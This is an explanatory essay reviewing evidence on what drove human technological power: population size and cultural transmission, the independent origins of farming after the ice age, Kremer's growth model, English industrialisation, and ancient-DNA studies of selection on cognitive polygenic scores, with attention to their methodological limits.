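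The anthropologist Dwight Read reached a similar conclusion in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), which argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific evidence supports the model. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) adds that the model works only if some people are implausibly skilled. It accepts that technology becomes more complex with population size under some conditions, but not in the way Henrich proposed.

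The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) modelled complexity as the degree to which the parts of a technology depend on one another, and found that population size then had a much smaller effect. Henrich and his co-authors reply that the effect remains in this model when learners copy the best person.

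Their main reply to the negative studies is that the theory depends on the number of people who share information, which a census doesn't measure. Hunter-gatherers often have contacts far outside their own band or language group, so a band of 50 may belong to a network of thousands. They also object that several of the negative results reuse the same data, and that one of the six studies contains no test.

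They are right about the census, but their reply makes the theory harder to test. Researchers may have missed the relevant contacts whether or not they find an effect. The Pacific study and the laboratory experiments are the best evidence for the theory because they partly account for contact or control it.

The dispute has since narrowed a little. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), the critics Vaesen, Collard and colleagues explain that they never denied that population size can matter. They object to archaeologists using it to explain changes in the distant past. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports growing support for risk as the better predictor among hunter-gatherers, and cites a count in which more than two thirds of the tests of population size failed to support it.

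None of these explanations relies on differences in innate intelligence between peoples, but they have different implications for intelligence in general. If risk explains toolkits, people mostly make the tools they need in their circumstances, which is closer to Pinker's view that a reasoning species can work out what it needs. If the number of learners explains them, people may be unable to keep a tool even when they badly need it. The contrast between Tasmania and the mainland shows that equally able people can have very different technology. It's much less certain that the Tasmanians lost a great deal of technology, or that their small population was the reason.

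### How connected a group should be

Later work casts doubt on the idea that everyone should be in contact with everyone else, an idea suggested by Henrich's formula, in which more learners are always better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Planes flew farther over the generations only when people saw a single earlier participant's planes, and these people did no better than those who practised alone. Those who saw more planes had access to better designs but did not make good use of them, perhaps because they could not keep so many in mind.

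Full contact can also make people too alike. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, partially connected groups accumulated more than groups whose members could all learn from one another. When everyone can see the most successful person, they tend to copy that person, and other promising approaches disappear. In the formula, contact increases *N* but may reduce *b*, the variety on which improvement depends.

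Groups that have developed separately have more to offer each other when they meet. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a 2017 paper, models several populations that invent things independently and then exchange migrants. The migrants bring together ideas from different populations, and some of the combinations are new inventions. A few of these may allow the land to support more people, who then produce more inventions. On this model, when the sea flooded the Bass Strait, the Tasmanians would have lost both people to learn from and the chance to combine their own inventions with those of the mainland.

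## Farming: independent beginnings after the last ice age

The warming that cut Tasmania off from Australia was global, and over the next few thousand years people in several parts of the world independently began to farm. Farming greatly increased human power. If a new mental ability was responsible, it must have appeared in each of these places at roughly the same time.

### Where farming began

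Andrea Matranga's *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) counts at least seven independent inventions of farming between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, while *Let's go fishing* reports at least eleven. The other candidates include New Guinea, where ancient ditches may have controlled water for growing taro.

| Region | Early crops | Years ago, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils, peas | 11,500 |
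| Mexico | Squash, later maize | 10,000 |
| Northern China | Millet | 8,500 |
| Central and southern China | Rice | At least 6,000 |
| Andes | Potatoes, quinoa | At least 5,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder, squash | 4,500 to 6,000 |

The dates are uncertain partly because researchers date different things. The figure for northern China is the age of the earliest farming villages then known, from *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001). But *Unravelling domestication* dates the first changes in millet itself to about 6,500 years ago. In Mexico, people grew squash for thousands of years before crops supplied most of their food.

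Richerson and colleagues think these beginnings were independent because each region started with its own local plants and had no farming neighbours at the time. Maize, for example, reached eastern North America about 2,000 years ago, long after people there had started growing sunflowers.

Farming began independently in seven places, three of them in the Americas, whose people had separated from those of Asia well before anyone farmed. A gene that made farming possible could not have spread from south-west Asia to Mexico in time, and an ability inherited from common ancestors would not explain why farming began when it did.

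The timing is also unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose people in Africa and Asia were able to farm 50,000 years ago, and farming was equally likely to begin at any time since. The chance that all four beginnings there would fall within the last 12,000 years is (12/50)⁴, or about 1 in 300. Some shared cause probably made farming much more likely after the ice age.

### A climate unfit for farming

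Richerson and colleagues propose that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, unavoidable afterwards. Greenland ice records abrupt warmings and coolings, many with spikes lasting only a decade or two. Off California, the sea temperature fluctuated by about 8°C during the ice age but by only about 2°C in the last 11,600 years. Bad weather still destroys perhaps a tenth of a country's crops, and the researchers think that disasters that now happen once a century might have happened once a decade during the ice age.

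A group that survived the bad years would still have struggled to improve its farming. Many plants are poor in protein or mildly poisonous, so people who live on them have to learn which to combine and how to prepare them, and have to reorganise their work. This takes many generations, and the climate would have changed before they finished.

The air also contained less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 when the ice age ended. Plants therefore grew more slowly and lost more water for the same growth. In one pair of models, land plants and soils held 33 to 60 per cent less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age.

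Once the climate allowed farming, competition favoured it. Farming feeds more people from the same land, so farmers outnumbered their neighbours and gradually took over the places where crops would grow.

The Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, provide a partial test. About 14,500 years ago they began to live in villages and harvest wild wheat and barley. They went back to moving around when the climate turned cold and unstable about 12,900 years ago, and farming began soon after this cold period ended. Carbon dioxide rose throughout the period, so a shortage of it can't explain why they gave up settled life.

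The theory is less able to explain why nobody farmed during an earlier warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. Richerson and colleagues suggest that the climate may have been less stable then, but also that people were very likely not yet mentally or culturally capable of farming. They therefore allow for a threshold in innate ability. Their evidence is that people's behaviour in that period looks archaic, which could reflect a lack of knowledge as easily as a lack of ability.

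The word "impossible" may also be too strong. According to *Let's go fishing*, new evidence pushes the cultivation of wild cereals back into the last part of the ice age. If so, some people already knew how to cultivate plants but did not become farmers.

### Seasons and storage

Richerson and colleagues emphasise unpredictable changes between years, while Matranga emphasises predictable changes within a year. Slow changes in the earth's orbit and tilt made northern summers hotter and winters colder. By 12,000 years ago, sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere varied more between seasons than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Foragers could store food for the hungry season, but then they had to live near their stores. Staying in one place makes it easier to learn to grow plants.

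In Matranga's model, a band can use a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ is the strength of the seasons. The valley provides nothing in July, but in December it provides γ more than the hill. A band that moves between them eats 1 + σ in July and 1 − σ + γ in December. A band that settles on the hill can store its July surplus and eat 1 unit in each month.

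The model values a diet by adding the logarithms of the two amounts, so a lean month does more harm than an equal surplus does good. Settling is therefore better when

(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

Suppose γ is 0.2. With mild seasons (σ = 0.3), a moving band eats 1.3 and 0.9, whose product is 1.17, so it should keep moving. With strong seasons (σ = 0.8), it eats 1.8 and 0.4, whose product is 0.72, so it should settle. Settling reduces its total food from 2.2 units to 2, but it prevents hunger in winter.

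This could explain why people accepted eating less. Early farmers were generally shorter than the foragers before them, but they also tended to have fewer Harris lines, which form in a child's bones when growth resumes after an interruption such as starvation. In the central Ohio Valley, foragers averaged 165 cm and had 11 lines each, while the first farmers were about 3 cm shorter and had four. Harris lines decreased in five of the seven places Matranga lists and rose slightly in one.

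He also finds that farming began earlier where seasons were stronger. In his main results, an extra 8°C difference between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier, although his introduction says 1,000. The same 8°C raises the estimated chance of inventing farming in a given 500 years from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 700. That estimate is fragile because it is based on only seven inventions of farming.

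Matranga checked four predictions in each of the seven regions, including that people settled and stored food before they farmed, and found that they held in 22 of the 28 cases. But in Mexico and eastern North America, people grew crops before they settled down, the opposite of the order he predicted.

### Population pressure and slow learning

In 1977 the anthropologist Mark Cohen argued that foragers gradually filled the world until shortages forced them to farm. Richerson and colleagues reply that populations grow far too quickly for this to explain the date. They use the logistic equation, in which a population *N* grows at

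d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *K* is the largest population the land can support and *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Growing from 1 per cent of *K* to 99 per cent takes ln(99 × 99)/*r* years. If *r* is 1 per cent a year, that is about 920 years. Even 10,000 people could fill Africa, Asia and Europe at one person per square kilometre in about 1,400 years, and modern humans had at least 30,000. Populations must therefore have pressed against their food supply many times without beginning to farm.

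The archaeologist Robert Braidwood proposed instead that people needed time to become familiar with plants. This is the best alternative to an outside cause, since populations with similar starting abilities and learning rates might reach farming at similar times. But Richerson and colleagues find that people made no significant progress towards farming for 30,000 years, then moved from simple foraging to farming villages in only about 4,000 years in the fastest case.

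| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| New mental ability | Farming starts where the ability evolved and spreads with the people who have it | Poorly, because separate populations began independently |
| Stable climate and more carbon dioxide | No farming in the ice age, then several beginnings | Well, but local causes must explain why some regions began over 5,000 years after others |
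| Stronger seasons | Early farming in highly seasonal places, after people settle and store food | Fairly well on place and on bones, less well on the order of events |
| Population pressure | Farming after a long build-up of people and growing hunger | Poorly on timing, though it helps to explain why farming spread |
| Slow learning about plants | Steady progress through the ice age | Poorly, because progress was sudden |

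The climate and seasonality explanations are compatible, since strong seasons could have given people a reason to settle while steadier years let them improve their crops. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation, and *Unravelling domestication* argues that no single cause can fit every region. The case against a new mental ability as the cause rests on farming having begun separately in different regions, so it does not depend on which outside cause was most important.

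Farming may also have required less insight than the word "invention" suggests. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scholars increasingly see early domestication as slow and unconscious. For example, people who harvest wild wheat gather more of the seeds that stay on the stalk, and they change the crop without intending to when they sow those seeds.

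### Stronger groups, weaker bodies

Greater numbers alone gave farmers an advantage in a fight over land. Farming also let some people do other work, because a family that stores a surplus can feed a potter, a smith or a soldier.

Grain ripens at a known time and keeps well, so rulers could collect it as tax and use it to pay officials and armies. In Mesopotamia, officials began to write more than 5,000 years ago, largely to keep accounts. Later scribes recorded laws, mathematics and astronomy, so this knowledge no longer depended on memory. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, argue that large, complex societies arose long after the capacity for cumulative culture evolved.

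Many individuals were worse off under farming. Early farmers were shorter than foragers and had more worn teeth, joint disease and infections. The scientist Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". A farmer who owed grain to a king may have had less control over his life than a forager did. But a kingdom of such farmers could dig canals, build walls and drive foragers off their land, though its people were no cleverer than the foragers.

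### More people, more ideas

The model in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains how growth could speed up without any change in individual ability. It begins with production:

*Y* = *Ap*^α

*Y* is total output, *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. The amount of land is fixed, and α is less than one, so each additional person adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore

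*y* = *Ap*^(α − 1)

which falls as people crowd onto the same land. Kremer assumes that population grows whenever output per person is above some level *ȳ* and shrinks whenever it is below. Population therefore settles at

*p* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1 − α))

Better technology thus supports more people, not richer people. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of *p* = (growth rate of *A*)/(1 − α)

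Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are, and that everyone can use each invention. If *g* is the inventiveness of one person, then

growth rate of *A* = *gp*

Combining the last two equations gives

growth rate of *p* = *gp*/(1 − α)

So a population twice as large grows twice as fast. A population of *p* takes 1/(2*cp*) years to double, where *c* = *g*/(1 − α), and the next doubling takes half as long. *g* stays the same throughout, so nobody becomes cleverer. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, a larger population also helps, but by preserving and improving a skill.

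In Kremer's data, annual growth is about 0.52 per cent for every billion people:

| Year | Population, millions | Estimated growth, per cent a year | Growth at 0.52 per cent per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If this pattern continued, population would become infinite on a definite date. In 1960 three engineers fitted a similar equation and announced, presumably as a joke, that the date would be Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer avoids this result in a fuller version of the model, where people eventually become rich enough to choose smaller families. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

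### Regions separated by the sea

Kremer also compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose after the ice age. They should have started with similar technology, and larger regions should have had more people and so more inventions.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Technology in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, Asia and Europe | 84 | 4.85 | Farming, cities, iron, guns |
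| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Foraging, boomerangs, spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Foraging with a simpler toolkit |

The four regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of a match would be 1 in 24 if technology and land area were unrelated. Kremer adds a fifth region, Flinders Island, near Tasmania, whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. This reduces the chance to 1 in 120. For Tasmania, Kremer relies on Diamond's Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* and repeats the doubtful claim that the Tasmanians could not make fire.

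The match is suggestive but weak evidence that population was the cause. Larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and people reached the Americas much later than Australia. The model also predicts the size of the differences poorly. When Kremer sets *g*/(1 − α) to match the density of Africa, Asia and Europe, the model gives 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of his own estimate.

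### How good are the population figures?

The main objection to Kremer's work is that its ancient population figures are not based on actual counts. Those before 200 BCE come from archaeology and anthropology, and those before 10,000 BCE are little better than guesses. Kremer answers that random errors would tend to hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast. He also finds a similar pattern in three other sets of estimates.

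However, those other estimates show how serious the problem is. Kremer's main source gives 7 million people for 4000 BCE, while the ecologist Edward Deevey gives 86.5 million. In Deevey's figures, annual growth falls from 0.07 per cent before that date to 0.01 per cent after it, although the population had grown sixteenfold by then. The overall relationship still looks strong in his data because the last few centuries dominate the calculation.

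Population growth certainly sped up over the long run, but the figures can't show that it was proportional to population in ancient times or that *g* stayed constant. Growth would also have sped up if people had become innately more inventive after they began to farm.

### Did farming change people's genes?

In their 2009 book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argue that farming greatly sped up human evolution, perhaps to a hundred times its long-term average rate, and that it changed people's minds as well as their bodies. Part of their reasoning resembles Kremer's, with mutations in place of inventions. A population 40 times as large produces about 40 times as many new mutations in each generation. Farming also brought new foods, diseases and ways of living, so mutations that had been useless to foragers could now help farmers.

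Good evidence shows that some genes did change. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, and so do most people. Among peoples with a long history of herding, mutations that keep this ability into adulthood became common within the last 10,000 years. Researchers have identified the mutations, know what they do and can trace the European one in ancient DNA. Another well-understood case is the sickle-cell mutation, which protects carriers against malaria. Farming probably made it more useful by helping malaria spread.

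The evidence for changes in cognition is much weaker. Problem-solving ability depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and nobody has found a single mutation that improves it the way the milk mutations improve digestion. Foragers also had to plan, which weakens the suggestion that farming favoured patience or planning. Some researchers have used ancient DNA to look for changes in polygenic scores, but researchers disagree about what those scores measure in ancient people.

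New mutations also take time to spread. A mutation with a 5 per cent advantage needs about 650 generations, or 16,000 years, to spread through a population of 10 million, according to the formula Yudkowsky uses for brain evolution. It could become common sooner in one region, and selection on many existing variants can change a trait faster. Cognitive change since the ice age is possible, but a single new mutation is unlikely to have transformed the whole species.

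Milk digestion does help the innate view in one respect, because it shows that separate populations can evolve the same trait when they adopt the same practice. Different mutations produced the ability in Europe and east Africa. Mental abilities might also have evolved in parallel among farmers. But farming could favour those abilities only after people had begun to farm, so their evolution would not explain why farming began. That evolution could have contributed to later growth, and Kremer mentions biological evolution as a possible influence on population before 200 BCE.

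## England's industrialisation and the question of genetic change

More than 400 generations passed between the first farms and the first factories, during which natural selection could have changed people's mental traits. If such changes contributed to later growth, England is the best place to look for evidence, because it industrialised first and has unusually good records of wages, population and inheritance. Chapman is almost certain that industrial power did not come from greater innate intelligence, but a few economists think natural selection contributed to industrialisation.

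### When English productivity began to grow

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much an economy produces from a given amount of land, labour and capital. They found no growth before about 1600, then growth of about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

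Nobody measured the output of medieval England, so they worked from real wages (what a day's pay could buy) and population. As in Kremer's model, crowding more people onto the same land lowers output per person, and wages fall with it. Their simplest equation is

*w* = φ + *a* − α*l*

where *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *a* the logarithm of productivity, *l* the logarithm of the number of workers, and φ a constant. The number α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. To estimate it, they used the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave an α of 0.70.

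Any change in wages that population can't explain then counts as a change in productivity. Suppose the population doubles and wages stay the same. Crowding should have lowered wages, so productivity must have risen by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

Wages rose after the plagues and fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly what they had been in 1300, which suggests that there was no lasting gain in productivity over those three centuries. Soon afterwards, wages began to exceed the level expected from their earlier relationship with population.

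The date of 1600 is a best estimate. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59 per cent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it began before 1680, though the evidence for 1600 is strong in the fuller versions. The method also can't distinguish zero growth before 1600 from the very slow growth, about 0.4 per cent a decade, that Kremer's population figures imply.

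The size of the later acceleration depends on what the model includes:

| Productivity growth, per cent per decade | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Coal accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows. Before steam engines, people got most of their energy from the land, as food, fodder and firewood, so a shortage of land held back everything else. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the importance of land in production fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. The productivity figure in the last row excludes this fall, counting it as a change in the structure of the economy. A history of power has to include it, because coal is the main reason energy capture rose so fast.

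These estimates conflict with an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who is also the best-known advocate of a genetic explanation. In his figures, England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find a rise of 95 per cent between 1500 and 1850, and Robert Allen estimates 162 per cent for farming alone. Part of the gap comes from a since-corrected error in Clark's 2010 series, which produced a false drop of more than a fifth in the 1540s.

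### Knowledge, wages and skilled craftsmen

The start of productivity growth around 1600 counts against the popular explanation that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made that argument in 1989, reasoning that a king who had to share power with Parliament and the courts could not easily seize people's property. But productivity had already risen by about a third between 1600 and 1680, in the simplest version of the model. Its growth rate then barely changed, from 4.2 per cent a decade in the 40 years before 1680 to 4.5 per cent afterwards.

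Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at changes closer to 1600, such as cheaper books, wider literacy, overseas trade and the sale of monastery land. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. They can't tell which of these changes mattered most, because so many happened at about the same time.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes industrialisation mainly to useful knowledge. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People who don't know why a technique works can still improve it by trial and error, but the improvements tend to run out. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European scholars, instrument makers and manufacturers increasingly shared both kinds of knowledge through letters, journals and public lectures. For example, Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712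 relied on atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated only in the previous century.

Some evidence from France supports him. In 2015 Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer reported that French cities with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the Enlightenment, grew faster after 1750. Ordinary literacy did not predict this growth, so a small number of well-informed people may have mattered more than the average level of education. However, the early spinning machines required little science. Bouscasse and colleagues also point out that it is hard to say exactly when a culture of progress should have started to raise output.

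Allen attributes Britain's industrialisation to high wages and cheap coal, which made machines that saved labour by burning coal worth inventing there and not elsewhere. He calculated that the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, would have been very profitable in Britain, barely profitable in France and unprofitable in India. His theory starts from the high wages of the eighteenth century, so it explains how growth continued and why it took the form of steam and machinery, but not how it began.

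Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda tested some of these ideas by comparing 41 English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. The textile industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills were common, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's explanation. Literacy, access to capital and distance from coal did not predict where it grew. In their account, coal had mattered earlier, as a cheap source of heat for metalworking. Generations of ironfounders, toolmakers and watchmakers had learned their trades where coal was available, and could build machines that others had designed.

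Boys learned watchmaking through years of apprenticeship, which is a very pure form of social learning. None of these explanations requires the English to have been innately cleverer than their ancestors or neighbours. But they don't rule it out, because a population slowly becoming more able might also have produced more scholars and better craftsmen.

### Clark's evidence from wills

Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* that people themselves had changed. The Telegraph (2007) described his thesis as a change in the "cultural – perhaps even genetic" make-up of society. His main evidence comes from English wills from the decades around 1600, which he studied with Gillian Hamilton. In these wills, the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest.

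Because the economy was growing slowly, there were not enough good positions for all these children, and many moved into humbler occupations. Clark argues that they took their parents' characteristics with them, so over many generations the population became more patient, more hard-working and less violent. Reason's *Did Human Genetic Changes Produce the Industrial Revolution?* quotes a New York Times summary that describes these as middle-class values. Clark also cites the fall in interest rates from about 10 per cent in the Middle Ages to about 4 per cent in the eighteenth century, which would be expected if lenders had become more patient.

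The wills are good evidence of who had children, at least among people with something to leave, but poor evidence of which traits those children inherited genetically. A prosperous farmer's son received land, schooling, useful relatives and his father's example as well as his father's genes, and any of these could have made him patient and hard-working. Interest rates might also have fallen because lending had become safer.

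Clark emphasises mostly traits of temperament. If he is right about them, England's growth in power depended on a genetic change that had more to do with patience than with innate intelligence.

Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, studied the family connections of 422,374 people with rare surnames in England, born between 1600 and 2022. Families kept their social rank to much the same degree throughout, even after compulsory schooling began in 1880. The similarities between relatives fitted a simple model in which status depends on the combined effects of many genes.

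*Genes, culture, and scientific racism* objects that Gregory Clark left cultural transmission out of his model, which therefore attributes everything that runs in families to genes. This is a serious gap because parents also pass on money and habits to the relatives who share their genes. Even a correct genetic model would not settle what happened before 1800, because families can keep their rank for centuries while the average ability of the population stays the same.

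### Galor and Moav's model

The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav published a formal model of selection and growth in 2002. In the model, some parents mainly want many children, while others prefer to have fewer and educate them better. Children inherit their parents' preference.

1. Technology changes slowly at first, and education raises income a little.
2. Income limits how many children survive, so families that invest in education end up with more descendants, although they have fewer births.
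3. Their share of the population grows, and a better-educated population improves technology faster.
4. Faster technological change makes education more valuable, until even parents who care only moderately about it decide to pay for it.

In a summary for the University of Warwick, Moav identifies the fourth stage with the industrial revolution. From then on, education and technology reinforce each other and no further evolution is needed. A small genetic change could therefore set off a large economic one. The model involves a preference for educated children, which again is different from innate intelligence.

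Clark himself objected to the model before its publication, saying that townspeople were better educated than country people but had fewer children. Galor and Moav replied that people varied too much for this to refute their prediction.

Galor later found some support for the central idea of the 2002 paper in the family records of early French settlers in Quebec, and told Brown University (2019) that the idea "is now supported by the evidence". The most fertile couples had the most children, but moderately fertile couples had more descendants after several generations. Galor thinks this was because they could give each child more. But Quebec was a farming colony that industrialised long after England, so if this kind of selection happened there, it did not bring an early industrial revolution.

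### Ancient DNA and cognitive scores

Until recently, nobody could check any of this against DNA from people who lived in the past. In April 2026 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues published the largest study of ancient DNA so far, in *Nature*. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, they compared 15,836 ancient people from Europe and parts of the Middle East with 6,438 modern ones. They found 479 variants that natural selection had strongly favoured or opposed in the last 10,000 years, compared with about 21 found in earlier ancient-DNA studies.

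A genetic variant can become more or less common without selection, because populations move and mix, and because of chance in small populations. To detect selection, Akbari's method treats the region as many small populations, each fairly isolated for a few hundred years, and looks for variants whose frequency changed in the same direction in nearly all of them. By this measure, selection caused only about 2 per cent of the changes in variant frequency.

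Selection also acted on combinations of variants. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, Reich says that the polygenic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years. (On most IQ tests, one standard deviation of test performance is 15 points.) This challenges the assumption in Chapman's argument that nothing relevant changed after people began to farm.

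The timing doesn't fit Clark's argument, though. Selection on the score was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, and Reich's team found no sign of it in the last 2,000 years. Reich had expected the opposite, if anything. A defender of Clark can reply that the method is best at finding trends shared across the whole region. It might miss selection confined to England between 1300 and 1800, which would cover only a quarter of those 2,000 years and a small part of the region.

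*Genomic Evidence for Clark's Theory of the Industrial Revolution* (Piffer and Connor, 2025) looked at this later period directly. Scores for educational attainment rose over time among 600 people who lived in Belgium, Denmark, England, Germany and the Netherlands between the eighth and nineteenth centuries. Moav's summary cites the paper for the claim that selection began around 1350.

The preprint comes closest to testing Clark's theory directly, but it is weak evidence for it. Its sample of 600 people from five countries over about 1,100 years averages roughly one person per country every nine years. If scores rose in all five countries, the rise can't explain why England industrialised first. Piffer (2025), in *Directional Selection and Evolution of Polygenic Traits in Eastern Eurasia*, also reports changes in such scores over time among 1,245 ancient people from that region, which makes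 a specifically English explanation even harder to defend.

Other results point in different directions:

- *Evolutionary trends of polygenic scores in European populations* (2024) reports rising scores for intelligence and education across Europe since the Middle Ages, and claims support for a "mild" version of Clark's model.
- *Genetic Selection After the Black Death* compared education scores among 269 people from medieval Cambridge and found no significant difference between those who lived before the plague and those who lived after it.
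- *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found that a score for general cognition rose among 3,244 ancient people from western Eurasia, whose remains are between 18,775 and 150 years old.
- Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, studied 7,244 people in five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals of selection, far fewer than Akbari's 479.

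The studies that report rising scores use much of the same ancient DNA and calculate scores from the same kinds of modern surveys, so they are not independent, and a flaw in the surveys would affect them all. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a more cautious study of Britain over the last 4,500 years. Of the 28 bodily and metabolic traits it tested, only skin colour showed evidence of selection across many genes, but it did not test cognitive traits.

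### Why polygenic scores are hard to compare

A polygenic score weights each genetic variant by how strongly it is associated with the trait among living people. Anyone who uses these weights to score a person who died in 1400 assumes that they reflect the variants' effects on the trait, and that those effects were the same in 1400.

The first assumption often fails. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains the main reason, which geneticists call population stratification. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans only because of diet. Some genetic variants will be slightly more common in the north by chance, and a survey that includes both regions will associate them with height. A score made from thousands of such variants will then falsely show a large genetic difference in height between north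 and south.

For about a decade, researchers believed that natural selection had recently changed Europeans' height. In 2019 two teams, one including Reich, showed that stratification accounted for all or nearly all of the evidence.

Family studies partly solve this problem. Brothers and sisters share a home and a region, and each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants, so differences between siblings are a much better guide to cause. A 2024 study by Tan and colleagues compared weights from ordinary surveys with weights estimated within families. For height, about 10 per cent of the effect in ordinary surveys did not appear within families, while for cognitive performance and income the figure was over 60 per cent.

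The Infinitesimal also calculated average cognitive scores for living populations from around the world. The European samples scored highest with the ordinary weights and the African samples with the family weights, and changing one technical setting reordered the groups again. None of these rankings measures anything real. Researchers usually build the scores from data on Europeans, and many of the variants in them only mark a nearby stretch of DNA that has an effect, so they become unreliable in populations with a different history.

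People who lived in the same place at different times can also differ in this way. According to Reich, European hunter-gatherers score three standard deviations below the modern average, and the farmers who replaced them score about the same as people today. If the score measured innate intelligence on the scale of an IQ test, the average hunter-gatherer would have had an IQ of 55. People with an IQ that low could not have made nets, boats and fitted clothes and raised families through European winters.

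Migration can change a local average without any evolution. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that education scores in Great Britain are lower in the poor coal-mining areas that powered the industrial revolution. People with more schooling have probably been leaving these areas for better jobs, so a future archaeologist who dug up graves only there might wrongly infer that mining made people less able. An archaeologist who digs up graves in a growing medieval town could likewise infer that town life made people more able, when people with higher scores had simply moved there.

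Reich's team did run a good test of whether their trend was an artefact. They used weights from a study of schooling in China, whose population has had almost no contact with Europe's over most of the last 10,000 years. The variants associated with more schooling in China today also tended to become more common in ancient Europe. Stratification within Europe can't easily produce that match, so natural selection was probably acting on some trait.

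It is unclear which trait selection was acting on. The variants that predict schooling also predict a faster walking pace, less obesity and a later first child. When researchers allow for the age at which women have their first child, Reich says, the signal for schooling disappears. He speculates that the underlying trait might be a willingness to wait or plan. The Broad Institute's account states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter. Even Piffer (2025), in a review of an earlier paper by Connor, wrote that he knew of no formal model for converting a difference in populations' scores into a difference in the trait.

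### How much selection could have achieved

The breeder's equation gives a rough limit on genetic change without using polygenic scores at all:

response = heritability × selection

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait among people in a population that comes from genetic differences. Selection is how far the parents' average, counting each parent once per surviving child, is above the population average. The response is how far the average moves in the next generation.

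A rough calculation can assume a heritability of 0.5 and selection on ability of 0.05 standard deviations per generation. Selection would be this strong if, in every generation, the more able half of the population had about 13 per cent more surviving children than the less able half. The wills Clark studied might imply roughly the same figure. If the richest tenth leave twice as many children as the poorest tenth, selection on wealth is about 0.2 standard deviations, and if wealth has a correlation of 0.25 with ability, selection on ability is a quarter of that, or about 0.05.

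The response is then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 standard deviations per generation. Over 20 generations, or about 500 years, this adds up to 0.5 standard deviations, or 7.5 IQ points. Over the four generations between 1800 and 1900, it adds up to 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points.

These are generous assumptions. The rise that Reich describes averages about 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, and about twice that in the Bronze Age, so the example assumes change five to ten times as fast. The comparison is loose, because he measures a score and not ability. Tan and colleagues estimate from family data that the heritability of cognitive performance is only 12 to 19 per cent, although their method misses rarer variants. But a change of 0.1 standard deviations in a century is possible, since the education score in Iceland fell by about that much over the last hundred years.

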